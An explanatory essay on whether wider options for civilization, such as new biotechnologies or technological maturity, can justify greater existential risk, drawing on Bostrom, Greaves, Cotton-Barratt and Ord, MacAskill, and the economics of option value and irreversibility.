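# Whether wider options for civilization make up for greater existential risk

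## What it means for civilization to gain options and run greater risk

Biologists can alter microbes to produce things people want. Companies already make milk proteins from microbes instead of cows, and other groups are working on algae that produce fuel and yeasts that produce plastics, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). The same skill could also do terrible harm, because someone who can design a useful organism is closer to being able to design a dangerous one, deliberately or by mistake.

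Most of this work poses no threat to humanity as a whole. *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (National Academies, 2026) finds that cell-like systems built from molecular parts generally bring no fundamentally new category of risk, though they do bring new uncertainty. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose proteins and nucleic acids would be mirror images of the natural ones, may be an exception. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that some scientists warn such bacteria could evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. A National Academies workshop on the subject also discussed a possible benefit of related research, the use of mirror molecules as medicines.

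How much risk is acceptable depends partly on how much good one expects in return. People routinely weigh the two when deciding whether to approve a drug or build a dam. Philosophers and economists have also asked whether humanity should want a new capability that would make the future much better but raise the chance that humanity has no future worth having. Answering that question requires some account of what it would mean to lose the future.

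### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) start with the obvious definition of existential catastrophe, extinction, and find it too narrow. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and watches everyone so closely that nobody can rebel. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans die. The eruption ends the species, but most of the loss came with the takeover, so defining catastrophe as extinction dates it too late.

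In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that humanity will die out eventually, whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the worry can only be about dying out too early. She also does not think it would be a catastrophe in itself if *Homo sapiens* gave way to successors who were equally intelligent and equally capable of feeling.

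Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, defines it more broadly. His definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, as well as "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". This definition correctly places the catastrophe in the story at the takeover.

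Cotton-Barratt and Ord then consider a version in which humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to avoid this regime as to avoid the inescapable one. But if it counts as one and humanity later escapes, the "permanent" loss of potential was not permanent. They say the problem arises because a civilization's potential is a matter of degree.

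Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 1 per cent, the figure Greaves uses in her version of the case. The takeover then cuts expected value from 100 to 1, which is a catastrophe. If the last chance of escape later disappears, expected value drops from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count that as a second catastrophe, because it destroys all the expected value that remained.

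Greaves tries several ways of defining "potential" precisely. If it means the value of the best future still possible, the takeover destroys none of it, because the 1 per cent chance of escape keeps that future possible. Defining it as how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could from now on leaves out the cases people fear, such as a lasting dictatorship, in which humanity doesn't act wisely. The only definition that avoids these problems is equivalent to expected value.

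Greaves prefers a revised definition, in which the loss must be permanent, meaning that it affects the whole future and not just one terrible century. The loss must also be a large fraction of what humanity would lose by going painlessly extinct at once. She suggests 90 per cent as the threshold but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. Her definition considers what an event would cause if it happened, not what people should conclude on hearing of it. For example, if a regime has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow and the public finds out years later, the discovery sharply lowers everyone's estimate of the future's value, but the takeover caused the loss.

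For most purposes, these refinements make little difference. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of the expected value of humanity's future. Existential risk is the chance of such an event.

### Existential opportunity

Expected value can also rise sharply. In the example, it goes from 1 back to 100 if humanity does escape the regime. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They call the chance of one happening "existential hope", though a plainer name is "existential opportunity".

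Their main historical example is the origin of life, which may have raised the expected value of the planet's future from very little to a great deal. They suggest that multicellular life and intelligence may also be examples, "to the extent that they were not inevitable". If life was bound to arise, the planet's future already had that expected value, and life's arrival added none. Greaves adds the industrial revolution to the past examples and mentions space settlement, human enhancement and friendly advanced AI as possible future ones.

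An existential opportunity is often just an existential risk described from the other side. Greaves considers an outcome that would make the future far better and is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible. Learning that it will happen raises expected value a lot, and learning that it won't lowers it a lot. Any action that makes the outcome likelier therefore reduces existential risk and increases existential opportunity at once. The two differ when the outcome is already very likely, because losing it would be a catastrophe but getting it would be close to business as usual. They also differ in ordinary speech, because people think of catastrophes as events. Cotton-Barratt and Ord remark that if life never starts on some planet, it is odd to speak of a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

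Anyone weighing a new capability could count the same value twice, by treating the great future it makes possible as a benefit and the failure to reach that future as an existential risk of going without the capability.

### Capabilities, options and value

"Civilization can do more", "civilization has more to choose from" and "the future is better" are different claims. Each can be true while the next is false, though it is easy to treat one as implying the next.

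A capability is something that someone can do. An option set is the range of futures that a civilization could bring about if it chose to, and that choice usually depends on many people who want different things. Suppose that engineered microbes could clean a polluted sea, but only if every country on its shore agreed to release them. If the countries cannot agree, the capability exists but the clean sea is not yet an option. A treaty can therefore widen the option set without any new invention. Bostrom lists both greater technological capability and resources and a greater ability to solve problems of global coordination as things that expand humanity's option set.

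A capability can also reduce civilization's options. Bostrom describes a technology that would give a great many people immense destructive power, with no defence against it and no way to keep it from them. In a large enough population, somebody would use it. Civilization would then lose the option of continuing, even though the people who had the technology could each do more than before.

Having more options does not necessarily mean a better future. Bostrom argues that a civilization also needs enough knowledge and judgment to foresee where its options lead, and values that have not become corrupted along the way. He counts it as an existential catastrophe if a civilization gains nearly every possible capability and then irreparably wastes them, for example by filling the world with wealthy machines that feel nothing. A sensible comparison should therefore use the expected value of the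 future, given how people are likely to use their options, rather than the value of the best option.

### The break-even test

The comparison itself is short. Call the value of the future K0 if civilization goes without the new capability and K1 if it has it, assuming in both cases that no existential catastrophe occurs. Call the chances of avoiding such a catastrophe P0 and P1. If a future after a catastrophe is worth roughly nothing, the capability is worth having when

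P1 × K1 > P0 × K0.

In the simplest case, there is no existential risk without the capability, so P0 is 1. If the capability brings a risk r, then P1 is 1 − r, and the condition becomes (1 − r) × K1 > K0. The largest tolerable risk is therefore 1 − K0/K1.

| Value with the capability, relative to without it | Largest tolerable risk |
|---|---|
| 1.01 times | about 1 per cent |
| 1.25 times | 20 per cent |
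| 2 times | 50 per cent |
| 10 times | 90 per cent |
| 100 times | 99 per cent |

A capability that doubles the value of the future is worth up to a 50 per cent risk of losing everything, and one that raises that value by 1 per cent is worth a risk of about 1 per cent. If civilization is already in danger, these percentages are proportional reductions in its existing chance of survival. If that chance is 80 per cent, doubling the future's value would justify letting it fall as far as 40 per cent.

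The 20 per cent row matches a published example. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the century and that the future, given survival, will be 10 per cent as good as it could be. Raising that 10 per cent to 12.5 per cent would then do as much good as removing the whole 20 per cent risk. MacAskill uses the example to argue for work on making good futures better, not for taking on more risk. But the same arithmetic implies that this improvement would offset the expected loss from accepting a 20 per cent risk.

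It also applies to safety measures that cost something. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from which the letters P and K come, has a case called Strong World Government. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A powerful world government would remove that risk, but it would also make the future 5 per cent worse for good, through lost diversity and more authoritarian control. The paper splits the effect of any such choice into two parts:

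(P1 − P0) × K0 + P1 × (K1 − K0).

The first part is the value of the change in survival, and the second is the value of the change in quality. If the future without the world government has value 1, the first part is a gain of 0.01 and the second a loss of 0.05, so the world government makes the future worse by 0.04 overall. Somebody following maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb of maximizing the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, would accept it anyway.

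The test depends on several strong assumptions. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a similar product of survival and quality, and it has to assume that the options being compared do not differ in how they affect survival after this century. A capability that makes this century safer and the next one deadlier would break that assumption, and P1 would have to cover both centuries. The test also counts catastrophes as worth zero, which they need not be. If the catastrophe were a lasting tyranny as bad as the present prospect is good (−1, say, against a K0 of 1), a capability that doubled the value of the future would justify a risk of at most one in three, rather than one in two.

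Many people will balk at the 50 per cent figure regardless of the algebra. Some may reject expected value as a guide to gambles of this size. Others may be picturing twice the wealth or population, but K measures value, and a civilization twice as rich may be only slightly better off.

### Where the disagreements lie

People disagree about the numbers being multiplied, especially K0, the value of the future in which civilization forgoes the wider options, but hardly anyone disputes the multiplication itself.

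*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any time, free and wonderfully happy, with war ended and nature restored. Intuitively, this society has at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future, and the paper grants that no better future would seem worth a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction to someone who could have this one for certain. If this intuition is right and humanity could reach such a society without some dangerous capability, K0 would be high and the tolerable risk low. MacAskill suspects that the intuition is misleading and that common-sense utopia may fall radically short of the best futures humanity could feasibly reach. If it has a hundredth of their value, and the capability would secure one of them, the last row of the table applies and a 99 per cent risk breaks even.

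Bostrom's definitions already favor gaining options. He uses "technological maturity" for capabilities close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved, and he counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches it, because a mature civilization could gain far more resources through space settlement and turn them into good lives far more efficiently. Someone who accepts this will give a low K0 to any future that permanently renounces advanced technology, however pleasant it is. *Democratising Risk* objects that the founding approach to existential risk builds contested moral values into the analysis, namely transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being) and strong longtermism, which puts effects on the far future first. The paper argues that, from another moral standpoint, the approach's conclusions can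 look like ways of increasing catastrophic risk.

Usually, though, the alternative to developing a capability now is developing it later, perhaps with better safeguards, rather than renouncing it permanently. K0 then has to include the value of getting it later, which can change the result completely. Suppose a capability carries a 10 per cent existential risk if people develop it now and 5 per cent if they wait, and waiting reduces the future's value by 1 per cent. Going ahead scores 0.90 and waiting scores 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. The value of the capability itself doesn't affect the comparison, because both paths lead to it. Going ahead could still be better if civilization faced some other danger during the wait. A 6 per cent chance of catastrophe in the meantime would lower the score for waiting to about 0.88.

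How bad a delay is depends in turn on whose interests count. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that a delay of even several million years is "brief" compared with a mature civilization's whole possible future. That makes sense on an impersonal view, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist. On a person-affecting view, here meaning one that counts only the interests of people who already exist, a delay of two hundred years is as bad as never gaining the capability, since all of them will be dead. If the capability would double the value of the lives they have left, the test allows them a risk of up to 50 per cent. An impersonal evaluator who thinks the delay would lose a hundredth of the future's value would accept a risk of only about 1 per cent.

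## Bostrom's account of expanding powers, from 2002 to 2013

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) wrote that "radically transforming technologies" such as nanotechnology and machine intelligence bring "unprecedented opportunities and risks". The paper is mostly about the risks, though he remarked in a footnote that nanotechnology could do a great deal for medicine, the environment and the economy. He spent much of the next decade working out how the opportunities and risks were related.

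Bostrom thought humanity had probably faced no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from a very rare asteroid or comet impact. He counted the first atomic bomb as an existential risk because some people worried at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but nobody could be sure beforehand, and people have to act on what they know. He expected much worse from future technologies. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and most of the leading dangers on his list came from advanced civilization itself.

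Bostrom still thinks humanity is safer with advanced technology than without it, partly because of how he defines existential disaster. His definition includes a "crunch", in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a society of beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives. Never developing advanced technology would guarantee a crunch. "Without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risks would therefore be nil", Bostrom writes, whereas with technology humanity has some chance.

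### What delay costs

If a technologically advanced future would be so good, every year without it seems a loss. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the size of that loss. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, each star might power 10⁴² computing operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so one star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, delaying settlement of the supercluster by a century would lose 10³⁸ potential lives, which Bostrom converts to about 10²⁹ per second.

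He also gives a figure for readers who doubt that software could have a mind. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, each second of delay still loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom argues that utilitarians should put safety before speed, because a catastrophe would lose the entire future and a delay would lose only a little of it. The argument for hurrying looks overwhelming on its own, since bringing space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. But he says that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

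He gives no working for that figure, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a good future would produce value at a steady rate for T years, and that humanity has a chance p of getting it. Its expected value is then p × T. Now suppose that a delay of d years would raise the chance by one percentage point. The expected value becomes (p + 0.01) × (T − d), so the delay is worthwhile as long as

d < 0.01 × T / (p + 0.01).

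If T is a billion years and the delay raises humanity's chance from 99 to 100 per cent, the longest worthwhile delay is 10 million years. If it raises the chance from 50 to 51 per cent, the limit is almost 20 million. Galaxies last for billions of years, so "more than 10 million" is a conservative figure.

The number of lives per second cancels out of this formula because it multiplies the losses from delay and from catastrophe equally. Someone who thinks the figures about stars and simulated minds are fantasy can therefore still accept the conclusion, provided that humanity could last a very long time on Earth. In 2013, Bostrom estimated that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, so reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives.

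The argument depends on treating distant value as equal to present value. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the far future counts for almost nothing, and reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about one year. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject such discounting.

(Later writers often use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the cost of never expanding into space at all, as the entry for *astronomical waste* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, points out. Bostrom's own figures measure the cost of expanding late.)

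The conclusion also changes if only existing people count. Extinction would then be bad because it would shorten some six billion lives by an average of about 40 years. Bostrom considers that comparable in scale to world poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not automatically come before everything else. However, some existing people might live long enough to benefit from space settlement, perhaps through medicine that halts ageing. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent. If extra years and resources keep making a life better, even that small chance could be enormously valuable to existing people.

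Those people would have a reason to want speed, since they could die of old age while waiting. Bostrom wrote in the 2002 paper that if a desirable future must include most of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a major existential risk. He did not try to settle whether a desirable future must include them. In 2003 he said only that someone with a person-affecting view has to balance deaths from old age against deaths from catastrophe, and he returned to that balance at length in 2026.

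### Whether the capabilities will arrive anyway

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) suggests that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that any possible technology could provide. He calls this the technological completion conjecture. It gives a reason to expect that humanity will get dangerous capabilities whether or not it wants them, in which case it would make less sense to ask whether it should.

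Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. The piles build up first where people pour, but if they keep pouring for long enough, the whole box fills. Similarly, research funding can speed up one capability and delay another, but the neglected capability still arrives eventually, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and broader knowledge have made it easy to develop.

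Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do it, even though research continues elsewhere. He also doesn't claim that people must use every capability they obtain, or that more capability makes life better, so he writes "technological development" instead of "progress".

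Much of the argument depends on the condition that research continues. Bostrom thinks humanity is unlikely to stop it permanently. Enough people would first have to turn against innovation, then enforce the decision everywhere for tens of thousands of years or more, so that no country or underground movement could carry on. Enforcement might require worldwide surveillance or technologies for controlling people's motives, and these could change human life as radically as the technologies people were trying to avoid.

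This is a good argument against expecting humanity to give up technology forever, but a much weaker one against trying to delay a particular technology. If the sand analogy is right, a society that postpones a capability will still get it later and loses only time. The analogy also leaves out the possibility that an early capability could kill the people pouring the sand. In that case, whether the remaining capabilities ever arrive would depend on the order in which they are developed.

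### Permanent stagnation and the other catastrophes

By 2013 Bostrom had replaced crunches and his other earlier categories of existential risk with four plainer ones. He uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, whether or not it is still *Homo sapiens*.

| Class | What happens | Forms it could take |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | A sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate |
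| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | A collapse without recovery, a lasting plateau, or repeated collapse and recovery |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity but gets only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can put this right | Never using mature technology well, or using it well only for a while |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently | Defeat by hostile extraterrestrials |

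Permanent stagnation is the class that matters most for the trade-off between options and risk, because in it the lack of options is itself the catastrophe. Bostrom thinks some forms of it are more plausible than others. The longer a cycle of collapse and recovery lasts, the more likely it is that some civilization will end it by reaching maturity or going extinct. A plateau might last longer if a regime used surveillance and drugs that act on the brain to make its own overthrow impossible. In 2002 he judged crunches as a whole much less probable than sudden extinction.

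According to a footnote, a civilization can reach maturity without using all the relevant technologies, as long as it could easily and quickly develop and deploy them if it decided to. People who could settle the galaxy but chose to stay at home would therefore not have stagnated. Whether they had wasted their potential, and so belonged under flawed realisation, would depend on what they gave up and how much it was worth.

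Bostrom notes that extinction and stagnation are descriptive categories, which can be applied without a value judgment, while the other two classes require one. Oddly, this means that a fair society of healthy, contented people that kept roughly present-day technology for a billion years would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's classification, however good its people's lives were.

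That alone cannot show that the society is a bad outcome, and Bostrom doesn't say it does. He writes that it is "on no account a conceptual truth that existential catastrophes are bad". If an existential catastrophe has to destroy most of the expected value of humanity's future, then the contented society counts as one only if it is worth less than half of that expected value.

Bostrom's case against stagnation is about scale, since a stagnant civilization would never gain the resources of other stars. It may also be unable to survive once the brightening sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now. These are serious considerations for anyone who adds up value across lives and ages, but they will matter less to someone who thinks a billion good years is enough.

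Bostrom also tries to persuade such readers. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases ethics about the future on a commitment to humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the arts, a more just society and the lives of our grandchildren. Bostrom argues that an existential catastrophe would end this project or drastically limit it. Extinction plainly would, but the contented society is a harder case, since it could keep its arts and its grandchildren and lose only some of its science.

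Bostrom finds maturity attractive partly because he thinks the risk of subsequent ruination may be extremely low if humanity gets the initial setup right. A disaster on one planet could not kill everybody once self-sustaining colonies existed elsewhere. Fewer dangerous technologies would remain undiscovered, and a superintelligent civilization would foresee dangers earlier. If new powers instead kept bringing new dangers indefinitely, reaching maturity would be worth much less.

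### Maxipok

Bostrom states the maxipok rule in the 2002 paper and again, almost unchanged, in 2013. The rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls it a rule of thumb at best, since people have moral aims besides preventing catastrophe. He intends it as a guide for setting priorities because, he argues, unselfish effort is scarce and people waste much of it on projects that feel good and achieve little.

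Bostrom distinguishes maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin has absurd implications here because no action can completely remove existential risk. At any moment, for example, a change in the state of empty space that began long ago in a distant galaxy could reach the Earth and destroy it. Every action therefore has imminent extinction among its possible outcomes, so someone following maximin would compare actions only by how well things go if the end is near. Bostrom concludes that, under maximin, we should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow".

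Suppose one policy gives humanity an 85 per cent chance of an OK outcome but requires some sacrifice now, while another gives an 80 per cent chance and funds a party now. Maximin favors the second policy, and maxipok favors the first.

Maxipok can also favor taking a risk. Suppose that developing a group of technologies brings a 15 per cent chance of extinction and otherwise leads to a good mature civilization. Without them, the chance of extinction is only 2 per cent, but there is a 60 per cent chance of permanent stagnation. The chance of an OK outcome is then 85 per cent with the technologies and 38 per cent without them. Somebody following maxipok would develop them, even though this makes extinction more than seven times as likely.

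The break-even test multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future, so a better future can make up for more risk. Maxipok has no term for how good an OK outcome is. Under the rule, a new capability counts only if it makes catastrophe less likely, including the catastrophe of never having such capabilities. A capability that would merely turn a good future into a better one therefore doesn't justify any additional risk under Maxipok. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of a paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, objects that the rule assumes most futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible.

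### "Keeping our options alive"

In the section "Keeping our options alive" of the 2013 paper, Bostrom bases the case for gaining capabilities on doubt about what is valuable, whereas the earlier arguments rest on confident claims about what makes a future good. He suggests that people may be deeply confused about value and might not even be able to imagine the best things humanity could aim for. If so, keeping and improving humanity's ability to recognize what is good and steer towards it has great option value, which is the value of being able to choose later, when more is known.

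Having the power to choose the future would not guarantee a good one. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they could choose a future that looked best at the time but was in fact dismal.

He therefore lists four things that humanity should have before it settles its future:

- far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgment;
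- a far greater ability to solve problems of global coordination;
- far greater technological capabilities and physical resources;
- values that the process of getting there has not corrupted and has, ideally, improved.

Technology and coordination widen a civilization's options, while insight and values govern how people use them. A civilization could have any of these four without the others. For example, it might be able to redesign the human brain, and agree worldwide to do it, without understanding what the change would do to people. It might also understand the effects but no longer care about them.

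In a footnote, Bostrom says that humanity would ideally even gain the means of collective euthanasia, for use in the fairly unlikely case that it decided, after long and careful deliberation, that a quick end was preferable. He adds that this option might be beneficial only if humanity had first become wise enough not to use it by mistake.

That footnote illustrates a wider point, that a capability can be disastrous if people gain it before they have the judgment to handle it, and worth having afterward. Bostrom makes the point with a diagram about finding a safe path. Humanity can grow in technology, coordination and insight, and an ideal situation might be high on all three. But the shortest path there may not be the best one, and humanity may have to develop the three in a particular pattern to get there at all. More of any one is therefore not always an improvement.

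Bostrom says that gaining certain technological capabilities before enough insight and coordination might doom any civilization. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, which stands for such a capability. Coordination through a world authority strong enough to monitor everybody and censor hazardous information could prevent this disaster, but without adequate safeguards the authority could become a permanent tyranny.

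The three dimensions leave out values, which are on Bostrom's list. This omission matters because a civilization could grow safely along all three and still end up wanting the wrong things.

### The rocket

These ideas lead Bostrom to question the usual aim of sustainability, which is often to bring civilization to a condition it could maintain for a long time. He compares civilization to a rocket. A rocket on the launch pad is in a fairly sustainable state, and a rocket in space can travel for a very long time, but one in mid-air with its engines burning can't stay there for long. If the crew burned just enough fuel to hover, the rocket would stay up longer but still crash when the fuel ran out. They do better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. Bostrom thinks humanity is like a rocket in mid-air, so it should look for a sustainable trajectory instead of a sustainable state.

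The rocket comparison is a good reply to the assumption that standing still must be safe, but it gives less guidance on how fast to move. A rocket that keeps hovering is certain to crash, and its crew can calculate how much fuel they need. Nobody knows how dangerous it would be for humanity to stay in its present condition for another few centuries, or which ways of advancing would end in disaster. Bostrom acknowledges that, unlike the rocket's fuel problem, the problem of minimizing existential risk "has no known solution".

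### Refusing and waiting

*Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Bostrom worked, argues that humanity should not stop technological progress even though technology can be dangerous. It gives five reasons. Some technologies reduce risks from nature or other technologies. A permanent failure to develop advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe. People may have reasons to act that have nothing to do with existential risk. An attempt to stop progress would probably fail, and the conflict or one-sided restraint it caused could raise the risk. There are also more cost-effective ways to reduce risk.

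Only the reason about permanent failure follows from Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, and it applies only to refusing development forever. A moratorium of fifty or a thousand years is not permanent stagnation if development resumes afterwards. The Future of Humanity Institute also accepts that it makes sense to stop or delay particular technologies, such as biological weapons.

Bostrom's own arithmetic suggests that a temporary halt would lose little. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a pause of a thousand years would lose about a millionth of it. The indirect effects could easily matter more. If the pause had one chance in a thousand of becoming permanent, and a permanent halt would lose almost everything, the expected loss would be about a thousandth of the future, a thousand times the loss from the delay itself. But if people used the pause to make the later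 technologies safer by one percentage point, they would gain about ten times that expected loss.

The same reasoning can favor speed. If humanity currently faces a high risk of nuclear war, for example, and some new capability would reduce it, getting that capability sooner could save more of the future than caution would. On Bostrom's impersonal view, the years gained or lost hardly matter compared with how the pace of development changes the chance of catastrophe. None of his four papers gives a general way to work out that change.

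Two people could therefore accept everything on his list and still disagree about what to do next. One might want a strong international authority established before anybody develops dangerous biotechnology, while the other might fear that authority more than the biotechnology and prefer to develop vaccines and sensors first. In 2002 Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but in 2013 he wrote that it "is not obvious" how humanity might best get from its current situation to the one he describes.

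## When more options are worth having

Bostrom argued in 2013 that humanity should keep its ability to choose later, when it knows more. Economists had studied the same idea in the 1970s, mostly for smaller decisions such as whether to build on wild land. They found good reasons to value flexibility, but they assumed a decision-maker who differs from a civilization in several ways.

### Why a longer menu cannot hurt

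Suppose someone has to book a restaurant today for dinner tomorrow. One restaurant serves only fish, another serves only steak, and a third serves both. The diner is equally likely to want fish or steak tomorrow. The dish they want will be worth 10 to them, and the other will be worth 4. Each single-dish restaurant is then worth 7 on average. The restaurant with both dishes is worth 10, because the diner can order whichever they want.

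Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices like this one, in which a person first picks a set of options and later picks one thing from it. Someone has a preference for flexibility if they consider a set at least as good as any smaller set inside it. They may also strictly prefer the combined menu to each of its parts. That would make no sense for a diner who already knew their order, since a menu would be worth only as much as the dish they were going to pick. Kreps proved that, given one further condition, people with this preference behave as if they were unsure of their own future tastes. They value a menu A by the formula

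V(A) = Σₛ max U(x, s).

For each possible taste s, the diner finds the dish x on the menu with the highest value U, and adds up these maximums over all tastes. (U already includes how likely each taste is.) Adding a dish to the menu can raise some of the maximums but cannot lower any, so an extra option cannot make the diner worse off.

Kreps's result holds for people who trust their future selves to choose well, but some people want a shorter menu. A dieter may prefer a restaurant without desserts because they expect to order cake and regret it. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's analysis to cover people who sometimes prefer to limit their own future choices.

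### Waiting before an irreversible step

Flexibility matters most when one of the choices would destroy it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could develop now or later but could not restore afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

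Suppose that nobody can withdraw a new technique once it is in use. There is a 90 per cent chance that it is harmless and brings a benefit of 20, and a 10 per cent chance that it does damage of 100. Using it now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour going ahead. But suppose that waiting a year would mean a loss of 2 and reveal whether the technique is harmless. People could then use it only if it was harmless, and waiting would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16.

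| What people do | Result if harmless | Result if harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it now | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Wait, learn, and use it only if harmless | 18 | −2 | 16 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and use it anyway | 18 | −102 | 6 |
| Never use it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People who wait give up 2 to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing 100, which is an expected loss of 10. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 8, although the technique is the same in both cases.

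Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, traces this advantage to a general fact about averages:

E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B]).

The left side is the average result when someone finds out what A and B are worth before taking the better one. The right side is the result when they have to choose between the two averages. If A is using the technique and B is leaving it alone, the left side is 18 and the right side is 8.

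Arrow and Fisher called that difference of 10 in the table, between waiting with learning (16) and waiting without it (6), quasi-option value. It is the value of being able to learn, given that people wait. A related measure is the value of being allowed to wait at all, which is 8. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck took this measure from the theory of financial options. Fisher treated the two measures as equivalent, but *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) shows that they can differ. Here they differ by 2, the amount lost by waiting.

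If people would learn nothing by waiting a year, they should go ahead at once, since that is worth 8 and waiting would be worth only 6. But research that caught half of the harmful cases, with no false alarms, would make waiting worth 11. Research that caught fewer than one in five wouldn't justify the delay. Going ahead would also be better if people could withdraw the technique quickly enough to limit the damage to 10, since using it now would then be worth 17 and waiting would still be worth 16.

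The example also counts against a permanent ban, because never using the technique is worth 16 less than waiting. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, similarly argues that postponing a decision about developing a forest is better than committing to preserve it forever, as long as development might turn out to be the better choice.

### When it is harder to say what keeps options open

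Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that immediate development is sometimes right even when people could learn more by waiting. They are defending Arrow and Fisher, who did not claim that people should never do anything irreversible. In the example, immediate development would be right if waiting cost more than 10.

Fisher and Hanemann also consider cases in which people can learn only by going ahead. An oil company may have to drill off the coast of California to find out how much oil is there, which strengthens the case for some drilling, though a few exploratory wells may be enough. Other questions can be answered without any development. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without clearing the forest, and Fisher and Hanemann think environmental questions are usually of this kind. Some questions about dangerous technologies may be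 too. For example, researchers might test isolated mirror-image molecules against immune cells without making a mirror bacterium.

Sometimes both acting and waiting close off options, as *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (Ha-Duong, 1998) describes for climate change. A country that cuts emissions early may spend money it can't recover on equipment it turns out not to need. A country that waits may let the climate change in ways it can't undo, or have to cut emissions much faster later. The advice to keep options open doesn't help either country until someone has estimated both losses.

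An irreversible investment can itself provide flexibility. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, discuss a firm that must buy machinery before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. Under some assumptions about how machines and workers combine, the prospect of learning the price makes the firm buy more machinery. Several economists had concluded from such cases that the results of Arrow, Fisher and Henry did not hold widely once people could choose how much to invest. Narain and colleagues argue that they do, provided one first identifies the choice that leaves the most flexibility, which need not be the smallest investment. Similarly, a civilization that develops nothing may not have the most choices later.

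The value of waiting may also be small compared with everything else at stake. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of value, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. The OECD found too few studies to say whether this is generally true.

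### When the chooser is a civilization

Kreps's diner can ignore the steak. A civilization may find it much harder to ignore an option, and it may also choose badly.

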